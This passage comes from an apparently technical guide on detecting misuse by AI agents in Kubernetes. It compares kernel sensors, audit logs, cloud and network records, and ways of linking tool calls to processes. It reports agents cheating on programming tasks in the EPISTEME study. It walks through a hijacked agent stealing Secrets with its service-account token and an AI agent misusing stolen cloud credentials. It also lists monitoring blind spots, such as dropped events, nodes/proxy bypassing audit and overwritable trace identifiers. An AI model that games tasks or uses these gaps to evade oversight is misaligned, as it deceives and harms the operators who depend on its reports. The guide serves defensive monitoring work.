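| `uid` | Linux user ID | 1000 | 1000 |
| `cwd` | Working directory | `/work/reports` | `/work/reports` |
| `exec_id` | Identifier of this execution | B | C |
| `parent_exec_id` | Identifier of the parent | A (the agent) | B (the shell) |
| `pod.namespace` | Kubernetes namespace | `sales` | `sales` |
| `pod.name` | Pod | `sales-report` | `sales-report` |
| `pod.container.name` | Container | `agent` | `agent` |
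| `node_name` | Machine | `node-3` | `node-3` |
| `time` | Time of the event | 08:00:12.414 | 08:00:12.417 |

Only the last of the agent's three tool calls necessarily appears among the process-execution events. If the agent's software fetches web pages and edits files within its own process, `web_fetch` and `edit_file` start no program, so a sensor that records only executions would miss both steps that turned a harmless script into a harmful one.

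The arguments can also contain secrets, such as a password passed on the command line. Tetragon has filters that redact these before the event leaves the sensor. One of its examples turns `--password=foo` into `--password=*****`. The filters match patterns that an administrator writes, so a password in an unexpected position stays in the log.

### Rebuilding the process tree

Process lineage is the chain of parents behind a process, and it links `python report.py` to the agent rather than to another program in the pod. A sensor reconstructs this chain from three kinds of events. A `clone` adds a child to the process tree, an `execve` replaces the program a process is running, and an exit marks the end of the process.

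Process IDs alone are not enough for this because Linux reuses them, and in the running example Bash and Python share one. Tetragon therefore gives every execution its own `exec_id`. In its published example, the decoded identifier consists of the node's name, a start time in nanoseconds and the process ID. An analyst can trace execution C to its parent B, then to B's parent A, and arrive at the agent. Tetragon's *Process lifecycle* explains that the same identifier links everything else the sensor records about a process, including file and network activity.

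The tree should keep each process's original parent, recorded when the process starts. If the agent's shell starts a background program and exits, Linux assigns the program a new parent, often the first process in the container. A sensor that checks the parent only after the shell exits would lose the program's connection to the agent.

A sensor that starts after the agent does will miss the agent's own `clone` and `execve` calls. Falco fills in this history from `/proc`, a directory where Linux lists running processes. Falco 0.44.0, released in May 2026, adds a faster method that reads the same information inside the kernel. Falco also uses these methods to repair its process tree after losing events. Neither method can recover a process that has already ended, so a shell that ran for a few milliseconds stays missing.

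### Seeing the token read

Since the theft starts no extra program, a sensor has to record file access and connections as well to produce something like this:

```
process  sales/sales-report  /bin/bash -c "python report.py"
process  sales/sales-report  /usr/bin/python report.py
read     sales/sales-report  /usr/bin/python /var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount/token
connect  sales/sales-report  /usr/bin/python tcp 10.32.0.19:41822 -> 10.96.0.1:443
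exit     sales/sales-report  /usr/bin/python report.py 0
```

The format follows Tetragon's getting-started guide. A basic installation produces only the `process` and `exit` lines. The other two require tracing policies, and the guide's starter policies may not be enough here.

Its network policy is meant to find traffic leaving the cluster, so it excludes internal addresses. Pods normally contact the API server at an internal address, so the policy would probably record nothing when the script requested the Secrets. A team that wants the `connect` line has to remove the API server's address from the exclusions.

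The guide's file policy covers a set of sensitive Linux files, and a team should check that the token is among them. Kubernetes stores the token behind symbolic links (files that point to other files), so a hook deep in the kernel may report a longer path than the one the script opened. A rule that accepts only the exact path above could miss the read. A team can easily find out which path the sensor reports by reading the token in a test pod.

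A legitimate report could produce the same five lines, but those lines narrow the search to one process and a few milliseconds, which the audit entry for the request cannot do alone.

### What a coding agent looks like from the kernel

*AI coding agents are running on your machines* (Hernández and Lo Prete, 2026) describes what three coding agents did at the system-call level. Hernández and Lo Prete work for Sysdig, which sells sensors and detection rules for monitoring such activity, so they have a commercial interest in showing how much other records miss.

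In one captured session, the agent went through its loop five times in 10 seconds. Each time, it started a new Bash shell to run one command, the shell exited, and the agent contacted its model again. The developer received a single reply, but the session generated 64 `execve` events, several outgoing HTTPS connections and a process tree several levels deep.

The five shells account for only a few of the 64 events. Hernández and Lo Prete don't say what the rest were, but a single command, such as a test run, can start many programs. If the agent had logged its tool calls, the log might have contained as few as five entries for the same work. The ratio of 64 to five is only an illustration, since it comes from one session with an unnamed agent on an unspecified task.

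Recognising an agent from these events takes some work. In the tests, Claude Code ran as a Bun program, Codex CLI as a standalone program, and Gemini CLI under Node.js, which many web applications also use. Tetragon's guide gives a Node.js application starting a shell as an example of suspicious behaviour. Gemini CLI starts a shell every time it runs a command, so a rule based on that example would need an exception for it.

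Event counts also do little to separate attacks from normal work. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 agent sessions in Docker containers, averaging about 3,500 kernel events each. Even on the kernel measurements that best separated the two, the median malicious session looked like the median benign one, and the differences were in roughly the most extreme tenth of values. These measurements were counts and ratios, such as the number of distinct paths, and ignored which files the agent opened. A rule that looks for the service-account token therefore uses information that the counts leave out.

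King and colleagues captured their events with `strace`, a debugging tool that intercepts system calls from outside the kernel. It lets researchers trace each container separately, but Houssel and colleagues consider the method inefficient, and a busy production cluster would need something faster.

### Falco, Tetragon, Tracee and Linux audit

Falco, Tetragon and Tracee are open-source sensors commonly used in Kubernetes. The Linux audit system, whose logging program is `auditd`, is part of the operating system and predates containers.

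| Sensor | Hooks | Filtering in the kernel | Can it block? | Kubernetes metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falco | Mainly tracepoints | By type of system call | No, it raises alerts | Container, pod and namespace |
| Tetragon | Tracepoints, kprobes, LSM and application functions | By argument, process, program, namespace or container | Yes | Container, pod, namespace and labels |
| Tracee | Tracepoints, kprobes, tracing programs and LSM | By process, program, user, container or pod | No, it detects and records | Container and pod |
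| Linux audit | The kernel's own audit points | By system call, access-control operation or watched file | No | None |

Falco sends every monitored system call to its main program and applies the rules there. A rule can therefore combine the process tree, the pod and the command line, but the main program has more events to process. Recent Falco versions can use either an eBPF driver or a kernel module. The eBPF verifier does not check the module, and Houssel and colleagues warn that a badly written module can crash the kernel.

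Linux audit is a useful fallback because most servers already have it, but its records do not identify the container. Some research systems group audit events by container afterwards. On a shared node, where the same user ID can appear in dozens of pods, a team would need this grouping to tell which agent ran a command.

Tetragon can block an operation by overriding a function's return value, so that the function never runs and the program receives an error, or by killing the process. InfoQ states that a killed process never completes the offending system call, but Tetragon's *Enforcement* states that killing a process during a write does not guarantee that the data stays out of the file. It recommends combining the two methods when the operation must not finish.

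Haesbaert, an engineer writing for Elastic, also treats killing the process as a substitute for LSM hooks. Elastic's container sensor uses these hooks, which return a permission error, where they are supported. Haesbaert explored the kill signal for older kernels and processors without that support.

Blocking would be risky in the running example because a policy that stopped Python from reading the token could also stop the legitimate report. InfoQ's advice to observe first, then alert, and only then block suits agents because their normal activity changes with the task.

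### Lost and incomplete events

The buffer between the kernel and the sensor has a fixed size. If events arrive faster than the sensor can process them, the buffer fills and the kernel discards new ones. Falco's *Actions For Dropped System Call Events* warns that losses can also corrupt the sensor's record of processes, files and containers, which affects rules that rely on it. For example, if the sensor misses the `execve` that replaces Bash with Python, it could attribute a later file read by Python to Bash.

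Falco's documentation gives rough figures from its users, normalised by the number of processor cores:

- Below about 1,000 kernel events per second per core, losses are usually not a problem.
- Above 3,000, the sensor may struggle to keep up.
- A loss of 1 to 2% of events on the busiest servers is acceptable.

One user reported more than 164,000 events per second per core on a 128-core machine, far above the level at which problems start. The documentation's sample log comes from a 96-core machine that handled about 970 events per second per core and lost none.

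A coding agent that produces 64 `execve` events in 10 seconds is far below these limits. The risk of losing events comes from the programs it starts, such as a large build that opens thousands of files, and from other workloads on the node. All containers on a node share the sensor, so a busy database could cause it to lose an agent's events.

A 1% loss is also more serious if it includes the only `execve` of an attack than if it includes one of a thousand reads of the same file. Falco counts lost events by category, including `execve`, file opens and connections, so a team can raise an alert whenever the count of lost `execve` events increases. Sensors can also number their events, so an analyst who sees event 57 followed by event 60 knows that two are missing and roughly when they occurred.

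Houssel and colleagues tested research systems that record the history of files and processes. Four systems that build a graph from this history lost 90 to 100% of events in most tests. eAudit, which only writes out a stream of events, monitored 81 system calls and lost none. It encodes events compactly, has a buffer for each core and prioritises some system calls. The result supports using simple sensors and doing complicated analysis on another machine.

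Falco's suggested remedies are larger buffers, fewer monitored system calls and more efficient rules. Falco processes its main event stream on a single thread, so spare processor cores don't help much. Version 0.44.0 prepares for a multi-threaded design but does not yet enable it.

An event that arrives can still be incomplete. An eBPF program can only copy a limited amount of text, so a sensor may cut off a long command line. Agents sometimes pass an entire script as one argument, and the important part may be at the end. If argument recording is on, the tool-call record is the best replacement for the missing text. Arguments can also be missing because the memory that holds them was not loaded when the sensor tried to read it. Falco counts these page faults separately.

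A sensor can report an event without its pod name. Falco's documentation says that container metadata may be missing if an event arrives before the sensor has finished looking up the container. A container that runs for only a second may produce most of its events before the lookup finishes. Tetragon holds back events that lack pod information and retries the lookup. A detection rule limited to a named pod will miss events without a pod name, so it is safer to have another rule for those events and add the name later from the container ID.

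Some gaps come from default settings. Tetragon's standard installation omits events from `kube-system`, the namespace for the cluster's own components, from its exported log to reduce noise. If a company runs a cluster-management agent there, the agent's commands will not appear in that log until someone changes the filter.

### What monitoring costs

Houssel and colleagues measured the overhead of different eBPF programs on a 24-core machine with Linux 6.1. The network test made 50,000 HTTP connections, the file test wrote 50,000 files of 512 KB, and the process test ran the small program `echo` 50,000 times. The figures are the increase in processor time over the same work without monitoring, averaged over ten runs.

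| Program and location | Network | File | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing, system-call entry | 0.76% | 8.12% | 1.15% |
| Tracepoint, system-call entry | 1.43% | 8.63% | 1.22% |
| Kprobe, system-call entry | 1.66% | 9.10% | 1.30% |
| LSM | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |
| Tracing, entry and exit of the security check | 1.22% | 10.01% | 2.04% |

Tracing programs add the least overhead when attached at the system-call entry, but an event recorded there does not show whether the operation succeeded. A tracing program at the security check needs a second attachment to record that, and it then adds more overhead than an LSM program in all three tests. Houssel and colleagues placed their LSM program after all other security modules, so it ran only for operations that those modules had allowed.

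These figures measure the overhead of small test programs that recorded a few identifiers. The process test captured when processes were created through `clone`, not `execve` with its arguments, and no rule engine examined the results, so a complete sensor will have more overhead. Kostopoulos, Tsakonas and Markakis (2026), in *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms*, reviewed published security tools and found a median overhead of 2.4% of processor use, rising to 10 to 20% on the busiest parts of the kernel. The tools and workloads varied, so the median is only a rough guide to the overhead on a particular cluster.

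File monitoring adds the most overhead in these tests, and much of that overhead can come from working out a file's path. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) measured a monitor that runs each time a process opens a file. Opening and closing a file took 1,318 nanoseconds without the monitor. Finding the path took about 169 nanoseconds, or 70% of the time the monitor added. For processes outside its policy, the monitor stopped before looking up the path.

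A team can therefore record process executions on every node and limit file events to the pods that run agents. The overhead depends on how the team applies the limit. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and monitored only one. Attaching an LSM program to that container's cgroup, which requires Linux 6.0, added 0.45% overhead in the process test. Checking inside the eBPF program which container an event came from added 0.85%. Collecting everything and filtering it later added 1.66% and doubled the number of records.

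## Kubernetes audit logs, cloud identity logs and network records

An agent with a credential, or anyone who copies it, can act without starting a process in the agent's pod. A sensor on the node may record the copying, but it can't record what the thief does on another machine. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes such a case, which the security company Sysdig observed on 10 May 2026. An attacker broke into an internet-facing notebook server (a web application for running Python code) and within 30 seconds was collecting cloud credentials from its files. An AI agent first used one of these credentials 48 minutes after the attacker's session ended, sending requests to Amazon's cloud through Cloudflare's network. Four minutes later, it was logging in to a second server with an SSH key from Amazon's secret store.

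Process records from the notebook server would stop well before the first cloud request, which appears only in the cloud provider's log. The Kubernetes audit log is the equivalent record for requests to a cluster.

### How the API server writes an audit entry

The API server can write an event at four stages of a request, according to the Kubernetes auditing guide:

- `RequestReceived`: the request has arrived, but the server has not started to handle it.
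- `ResponseStarted`: the server has sent the headers of its reply but not the body. This stage exists only for long-running requests, such as a watch, in which the client stays connected to receive changes.
- `ResponseComplete`: the server has sent the whole reply.
- `Panic`: the server failed internally while handling the request.

One request can produce several events, all with the same `auditID`. A rule that counts how many Secrets an account has read should count distinct IDs, or it may count each read twice.

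An administrator's policy file sets one of four levels of detail for each kind of request.

| Level | Requester, time, action and resource | Body of the request | Body of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Metadata | Yes | No | No |
| Request | Yes | Yes | No |
| RequestResponse | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The policy is an ordered list of rules, and the first rule that matches a request determines its level. A broad rule at level None near the top therefore overrides more specific rules below it. The server doesn't log requests that match no rule, so a policy usually ends with a rule that records everything else at the Metadata level.

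The response to a request for all Secrets includes their contents, so logging it at the RequestResponse level would copy every password into the audit log. The sample policy in the guide logs Secrets at the Metadata level and pods at RequestResponse. The extra detail is useful for pods because the request body contains the settings that make a new pod dangerous.

The audit level can also determine whether a detection rule works. Elastic's *Kubernetes User Exec into Pod* (2022), which detects people opening shells in pods, matches only entries logged at the Request level. The Kubernetes guide offers a minimal policy that logs everything at the Metadata level. In a cluster with that policy, the log would contain every shell session, but the rule would never fire.

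The API server can write events to a file or send them to a web service. When it writes to a file, it processes each event before replying to the client by default. When it sends to a web service, it batches events from a buffer of 10,000 by default and drops new events when the buffer is full. The default limits allow an average of ten batches a second of up to 400 events each, or 4,000 events a second. A single agent is unlikely to reach that, but a busy cluster might. The server also counts export errors, which a team can monitor.

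### The entry for the stolen Secrets

In the running example, `report.py` requested every Secret in the `sales` namespace. At the Metadata level, the main fields of the entry would look like this:

```json
{
  "kind": "Event",
  "apiVersion": "audit.k8s.io/v1",
  "level": "Metadata",
  "auditID": "5f1c2a7e-83d4-4b19-9c60-2e7f0a41d8b3",
  "stage": "ResponseComplete",
  "requestURI": "/api/v1/namespaces/sales/secrets",
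  "verb": "list",
  "user": {
    "username": "system:serviceaccount:sales:report-agent",
    "extra": {
      "authentication.kubernetes.io/pod-name": ["sales-report"],
      "authentication.kubernetes.io/credential-id": ["JTI=9b0e61c4-..."]
    }
  },
  "sourceIPs": ["10.32.0.19"],
  "userAgent": "python-requests/2.32.3",
  "responseStatus": {"code": 200},
  "requestReceivedTimestamp": "2026-11-30T08:00:12.731204Z",
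  "stageTimestamp": "2026-11-30T08:00:12.738950Z",
  "annotations": {"authorization.k8s.io/decision": "allow"}
}
```

The theft is visible in two fields, `verb` and `requestURI`. A legitimate run would have the verb `get` and a URI ending in the name of one Secret. Many audit rules identify the resource by another field, `objectRef`, but according to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, that field does not apply to list requests. A team can send a test list request to check whether its cluster records `objectRef`, and write the rule to match the URI if it does not.

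The client controls some of the other fields, including the user agent and every source address except the last in the list. The Kubernetes documentation warns that the user agent must not be trusted. An unfamiliar user agent is a reason to look closer at a request, but a client can fake a familiar one.

The pod name is more useful because it comes from the token, while the last source address comes from the connection. If somebody copied this token and used it in another pod, the entry would contain the name `sales-report` and the other pod's address. To detect the mismatch, a team needs a record of which pod had which address at the time. The comparison fails if a proxy between the pod and the API server replaces the address. In the running example, the name and address would match because the script ran in the agent's own pod.

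### Requests that suggest misuse

Most requests to the API server are routine, but the ones in this table deserve attention because each can extend what the requester is able to do.

| Request | How it appears in the log | What the requester gains | Common legitimate reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Secrets | `get`, `list` or `watch` on `secrets` | Passwords and keys | An application loads its own password |
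| Create a service-account token | `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` | The permissions of that account | Node software obtains tokens for pods |
| Review one's own permissions | `create` on `selfsubjectrulesreviews` | A list of what the credential allows | An administrator checks access |
| Open a shell in a pod | `get` or `create` on `pods/exec` | Commands in that container | Debugging |
| Create a privileged pod or host mount | `create` on `pods`, with the settings in the request body | Access to the node | Storage and monitoring software |

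Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that `list` and `watch` reveal the contents of Secrets, just as `get` does. A rule that looks only for `list` would miss a program that collects Secrets one at a time with `get`. Elastic has separate rules for listing Secrets across a cluster and for reading many in quick succession.

A program with permission to create service account tokens can request one from the API server for any account the permission covers, including an account with more privileges than its own. Elastic's *Kubernetes Service Account Token Created via TokenRequest API* (2026) points out that this leaves no trace in the file system. A rule that watches for reads of the mounted token file therefore can't detect it. Elastic's rule excludes the node software and cloud components that routinely create tokens, and it may need further exceptions for a company's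 own automation.

**Permission reviews.** A permission review changes nothing and reveals no Secret. It is suspicious because software written for one job has little need to check its permissions, while someone who has just obtained an unfamiliar credential does. This signal is somewhat weaker for agents, since a general-purpose operations agent might reasonably check its permissions before attempting a repair. The sales-report agent has no such reason to check.

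An agent that can create pods can indirectly use any service account in the namespace, because a new pod can run under any of them. The pod can also mount any Secret in the namespace. If it is privileged or has a `hostPath` volume, which is a directory on the node's disk, it can gain access to the node.

A host mount or its requester can be hard to spot in the log. An account that can create PersistentVolumes (storage that pods can claim) can define one as a directory on the node. The pod's specification then contains only a claim on the storage, so a rule also has to check the PersistentVolume's definition. If an agent creates a Deployment (an instruction to keep a set of pods running), a Kubernetes controller creates the pods, so their entries contain the controller's account and the agent's account appears only in the entry for the Deployment.

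The audit log also includes requests that the API server refused, if the audit policy covers them. A run of refusals from an agent's account is worth knowing about, because it may mean that the agent is testing what it is allowed to do, or just that somebody misconfigured it.

An account with access to `nodes/proxy` can run commands in any pod on a node through the kubelet, the Kubernetes program on each node. Kubernetes warns that this access bypasses audit logging and that the read permission `get` is enough to use it. An agent should almost never have this access. If one does, a kernel sensor on the node can still record the commands.

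### What the log contains of a shell session

When someone runs `kubectl exec`, the audit entry includes the account, the time, the pod and the command that opened the session. For an interactive shell in the sales-report pod, the URI would be:

```
/api/v1/namespaces/sales/pods/sales-report/exec?command=sh&container=agent&stdin=true&stdout=true&tty=true
```

If a person runs a single program, such as `kubectl exec sales-report -- cat config.yaml`, the URI in the audit log contains the whole command. If they open `sh` and type inside it, the log contains only `sh`, so it doesn't show whether they then read a log file or searched the container for passwords.

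A kernel sensor can record the missing commands but not which user ran them. According to *KEP-6035*, a proposal to change Kubernetes, the API server forwards the session to the kubelet with the server's own credentials and drops the audit ID. An analyst can match the audit and sensor records by time if only one session was open, but can't tell from them which user ran a given command if two sessions on the same pod overlapped.

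The proposal would pass the audit ID into the session as an environment variable. A sensor would read it when the first program in the session starts and attach it to every later event from that program and its descendants. An analyst could then look up the ID in the audit log to find the user. The user's name would never reach the node. But a program in the session could overwrite the variable, so the proposal describes it as a hint for matching records and leaves protection against tampering to later work.

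Until such a link exists, a team can put a proxy in front of the API server to record the contents of sessions. Tailscale built one that records commands and their output, but has deprecated the feature and plans to end support in August 2027.

### Cloud identity logs

Pods often have an identity in the company's cloud account as well as in the cluster. On Amazon's cloud, a pod can exchange its service-account token for temporary credentials for a role, a named set of cloud permissions. Programs can also get credentials from their machine's metadata service, which they reach at a local address. In the July 2026 incident, agents obtained cloud credentials from that service and exploited service accounts that had too many permissions, according to an account on programmer Simon Willison's blog.

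The Kubernetes audit log does not include requests that a program makes to the cloud provider's API using cloud credentials. Amazon logs these requests in CloudTrail, which records the identity, action, time and source address. Elastic recommends watching CloudTrail for two kinds of change.

One signal is the first time an identity calls `GetCallerIdentity`. This request returns the account and role that a credential belongs to, much as `whoami` returns the current user on Linux. It needs no permission, so it works with any valid credential, and someone who has found an unlabelled key will often try it first. In the case Clark describes, it was the agent's first call, and the agent was fetching an SSH key 21 seconds later. Ordinary deployment tools make the same call, so repeat calls from an identity are less useful as a signal.

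Another sign of misuse is a credential used from a new network. An agent in a cluster normally reaches the cloud API from the cluster's own network, so if the same role is used from an unrelated hosting company's network, someone has probably copied the credential. Some of Elastic's rules compare the organisations that own the networks. This produces fewer false alarms than comparing individual addresses, which change often. Neither comparison detects misuse from inside the agent's pod, because those requests come from the usual network.

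The agent in Clark's case made 12 requests for secrets in 22 seconds from 11 addresses. Cloudflare's network spread the requests across these addresses, which Clark notes defeats detection based on counting requests per address. Grouping the requests by credential would work better. The attacker had collected only two cloud credentials, so the 12 requests would fall into at most two groups, and a credential used from several addresses within half a minute is suspicious in itself.

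### Network and DNS records

A flow log lists network connections, with the source and destination addresses, ports, time and amount of data for each. DNS logs list the names that programs looked up before connecting. Neither normally contains the data itself, and most traffic is encrypted anyway. But they can cover connections made by any program, even if the agent's software recorded nothing.

In the running example, the flow log would contain one short connection from the pod to the API server. If the script had then sent the Secrets to an outside server, the log would also contain a second connection. Its destination would be a much more useful signal than its size, because a namespace's passwords may amount to a few kilobytes, less than an ordinary web page. Volume is a better signal for the theft of a database or a model's weights.

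A destination is suspicious only in comparison with the agent's usual destinations, and some agents have no usual set. In InfoQ's account of running a diagnostic agent, one investigation might contact a single log service while another combined data from four or more systems. The team concluded that it could not write a network policy to cover whatever the agent might decide it needed. Such a policy would be even harder to write for an agent that browses the web, since it contacts new sites as part of its job. For the sales-report agent, however, a list of expected destinations would be short enough to maintain.

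Attackers can also use destinations that don't look suspicious. According to Elastic, the agents in the July 2026 intrusion exchanged instructions and data through ordinary public services, including text-sharing sites, and switched between them. A list of known malicious domains would not have helped much. Elastic recommends looking for an agent or data-processing program that connects to an unusual domain for the first time, especially just after it has encoded or split up data. This check requires a sensor that links the connection to a process, because a flow log has only the address.

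IP addresses in network records can be hard to trace to a pod. Kubernetes reuses a pod's address after the pod is gone, so an analyst must look up which pod had it at the time. Traffic leaving a cluster often carries the node's address, in which case a firewall outside the cluster can't distinguish the agent's traffic from that of other pods on the node. Pods usually send DNS lookups to a server inside the cluster, which forwards them, so DNS logs collected further along show that server as the source. It is best to collect both traffic and DNS records inside the cluster.

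A DNS lookup does not prove that a connection followed, and a program that connects directly to an IP address makes no lookup. A team with both DNS and connection logs can check for external connections that have no matching lookup. Some of these will be harmless, because programs also reuse cached DNS answers.

### Which agent, which session, which user

All of these logs identify an account or an address, but investigators usually want to know more. If ten agents share the `report-agent` service account and each works for several employees, their audit entries all have the same username, which doesn't show which agent acted, in which conversation, or at which employee's request.

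Newer fields in the audit log help with the first of these. Since version 1.32, Kubernetes has put a unique identifier in every service-account token as a stable feature. The API server records this identifier when it issues the token and in the entry for each request made with that token. *KEP-4193*, the Kubernetes design document, describes an administrator who notices strange requests, takes the identifier from their entries, and searches for the entry in which the server issued the token. That entry contains the account that requested it. If that account was itself using a requested token, the administrator can repeat the search to follow the chain back.

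This separates pods that share a service account, because each pod has its own tokens, but not conversations inside one long-running pod, which use the same token. InfoQ's team avoided that problem by running each investigation as a Kubernetes Job, which gets its own pod and ends when the work is done. The Job's name contained the investigation's number, and Kubernetes builds the pod's name from the Job's, so an audit entry with the pod name would identify the investigation even though the service account was shared. Starting a Job took two to five seconds, which the team considered negligible for investigations that lasted at least 90 seconds.

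The same team was less careful with passwords for outside systems. Its agents all obtained them through a single identity in Vault, a program that issues and revokes credentials, because the team had judged that separate identities were not worth the extra work. After using the system in real incident reviews, the team decided that it should have given each investigation its own identity from the start, so that it could tell which credentials Vault had created for which investigation.

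Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them, but do little to identify who used them. In Clark's case, about 62 minutes passed between the start of the credential theft and the first cloud request. A one-hour credential would have expired by then, although an attacker who expected this could have acted sooner. The token that Kubernetes places in a pod stops working when the pod is gone, but Kubernetes' *KEP-1205* makes binding to a pod optional for tokens that a program requests through the API. An agent that requests an unbound token could keep its access after its pod is gone, which is another reason to watch for token creation.

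To record the employee as well, an agent's software can use impersonation, a Kubernetes feature that lets one account make a request as another. The audit entry then lists the agent's account under `user` and the employee under `impersonatedUser`. The API server also applies the employee's permissions to the request, so the request can't do anything the employee couldn't. If the agent's account has broad impersonation rights, a hijacked agent could act as almost anyone, so an administrator should limit those rights to the specific people the agent serves.

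There is no settled way to do this across clusters, clouds and tool servers. In the KubeFM interview, Martin called agent identity "still wide open". Some identity vendors want to give every agent and sub-agent, and potentially each tool call, a separate identity like an employee's. Martin said that workload identity, which gives credentials to a running program, already works at the scale of the largest cloud providers. It would identify the pod reliably, but a pod that serves many users would still need to record which user each request was for.

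## Linking a tool call to the processes it caused

A tool-call record contains the purpose of an action but not its effects, and a process event contains an effect but not its purpose. To explain the stolen Secrets in the running example, an investigator would need both, and might start with these records from the agent's software, a kernel sensor and the API server:

```
08:00:12.409  tool call  call_103      shell: python report.py
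08:00:12.414  process    execution B   /bin/bash -c "python report.py"
08:00:12.417  process    execution C   /usr/bin/python report.py
08:00:12.719  read       execution C   the service-account token
08:00:12.724  connect    execution C   10.32.0.19 -> 10.96.0.1:443
08:00:12.731  audit      5f1c2a7e-...  list Secrets in namespace sales
```

The six lines are easy to link here because no other lines surround them. In a real log they would be scattered among thousands of others, and the first two have only the text of the command in common. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) warns that a false link can do more damage than one acknowledged as missing, because it can blame one agent for what another did.

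Some tool calls, such as `web_fetch` and `edit_file` in the running example, may not start a process. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same gap for the read, edit and search tools built into coding agents. A missing process is therefore suspicious only for tools that normally start one.

### Passing an identifier to the new process

The agent's software can create the link itself when it starts a process. Every Linux program receives environment variables, which are named pieces of text, from the program that starts it. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers*, a specification now marked stable, describes how to use them for tracing. The parent copies its own variables, adds the trace context to the copy and starts the child with it. In the common W3C format, the added variable looks like this:

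```
TRACEPARENT=00-7d3e9a51c2b84f06a1d95e30b7c4f826-3fa1c07be2d94586-01
```

The four parts are the format version, the trace identifier, the parent span identifier and a sampling flag. According to Anthropic, Claude Code sets this variable for each Bash or PowerShell command while tracing is active, using the span of the current tool execution. In the running example, Bash would receive the span identifier for `call_103`, and Python would inherit it from Bash.

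Anthropic intends `TRACEPARENT` to let a script that produces its own spans attach them to the agent's trace. Few ordinary scripts do that, and a malicious one won't. But a kernel sensor can also use the variable. Tracee's execution event includes environment variables, so a team could extract the span identifier and match it exactly to a span in the agent's trace. Pods' environment variables often contain passwords too, so the team should store only `TRACEPARENT` and discard the rest.

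The variable will often be missing, since tracing is off by default. Even with tracing on, Claude Code omits the variable if the agent sends its model requests to a custom address, because some proxies reject the matching network header. A company that routes model traffic through a gateway for security would lose this link unless it also set `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1`.

Environment variables also work only for tools that start a new process for each call. Some agents keep one shell open and run every command in it, so each command inherits the identifier the shell received at the start. A tool server that runs for the whole session has the same problem. The identifier then has to be included in each message. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* describes this for applications built on its command-line agent, where the trace context is sent with the request so that the application's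 work appears under the right tool call.

The link breaks if the agent asks another program to start the process. For example, when an agent runs a container through Docker, the Docker service starts the container, which doesn't receive the agent's environment variables by default. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem: a kernel probe attached to a single process missed its child processes and any tools in Docker containers. The researchers therefore added filters for Docker commands and for every system call that creates a process.

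A hijacked script can also delete or replace the variable before starting another program. Process lineage helps because a sensor can take the identifier from the agent's first shell and apply it to all of that shell's descendants. Even then, the matching span may be missing. Anthropic warns that Claude Code reports no error by default when an export fails. Claude Code sends traces every five seconds, and any it hasn't sent are lost if the process is killed.

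### Recording purpose and effect together

The agent's software can also record both the tool call and its effects itself. In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) built a coding agent that must declare a type of action, such as collecting information or changing state, and give a reason before it can run a shell command. The software compares the files in the agent's workspace before and after each call. If calls run one at a time and nothing else can write to the workspace, any change must come from that call.

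Bobadilla and colleagues tested this on programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Agents cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs, and the record exposed 44 of them (90%). In all 44, the agents disclosed the cheating in their stated reasons. The comparison with the files contradicted the declared type of action in only three runs and exposed no additional cheating. One explanation is that agents mostly cheated with file-editing tools, for which the software assigned the type itself, so there was no claim to check.

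An agent following hidden instructions can't be relied on to show the same candour. The file comparison would not detect the theft of the Secrets either, because reading a token and sending a request don't change any files in the workspace.

### Matching by command and time

Without a shared identifier, software has to infer which processes a tool call caused. When a tool call declares a command, ExecWeave, the tool that Wong and Chen built, searches the process events for up to three seconds, stopping sooner if the call finishes or the agent declares another command. A process is a candidate if its program name or arguments fit the command. ExecWeave links the call to a process only if there is exactly one candidate, and it marks the link as inferred.

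Wong and Chen tested this rule on artificial event streams with known correct answers. When several processes matched the command, ExecWeave made no link, while a version that always chose the nearest process made false links. But when Wong and Chen removed the true process and left a similar one, ExecWeave could link the call to the wrong process, because nothing in the data indicated that a record was missing. A simpler rule that compared only the program's path did just as well on these tests.

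Sensors that work by taking snapshots often miss processes. ExecWeave's portable collector lists the running processes at intervals, so it can miss one that starts and ends between two snapshots. In a test with 30 processes that each lasted about 16 milliseconds, it found 18 when it took a snapshot every 20 milliseconds and none when it took one every 500 milliseconds. It also made three test workloads take 62 to 409% longer. An eBPF sensor is much better for matching processes to tool calls because it records each execution as it happens, although it can still lose events when its buffer is full.

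On Linux, the text of a command is reliable evidence for linking a tool call to a process, provided the agent's software passes the command to the shell as an argument. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the commands that agents sent with the commands that shells received. On Linux, every command passed as an argument arrived as written, including all 161,214 in the largest group of calls. Commands sometimes changed when the software typed them into an open shell, escaped special characters, or split and rejoined them.

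Windows was less reliable, with Claude Code's Bash tool changing 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. So exact text matching should usually work for agents in Linux containers, as long as it allows for anything the agent's software adds around the command.

### AgentSight: combining model traffic with kernel events

AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, needs no cooperation from the agent. It collects the purpose of an action from the agent's conversation with its model and the effects from the kernel. The process has four steps:

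1. An eBPF program attaches to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, two functions in the library that encrypts network traffic. The agent passes data to the first before encryption and receives data from the second after decryption, so the program can copy both prompts and responses as plain text. Models often send a response in small pieces, which AgentSight reassembles.
2. A second eBPF program records process executions, file opens and connections. It follows the agent's process tree and discards events from unrelated processes before they leave the kernel.
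3. A program outside the kernel links each model response to the events that it appears to have caused.
4. A second language model reads the linked trace, with instructions to act as a security analyst, and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

The third step relies on process lineage leading back to the agent, timing within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the model's response, and argument matching. For argument matching, AgentSight searches the arguments of later system calls for file names, web addresses or commands from the response.

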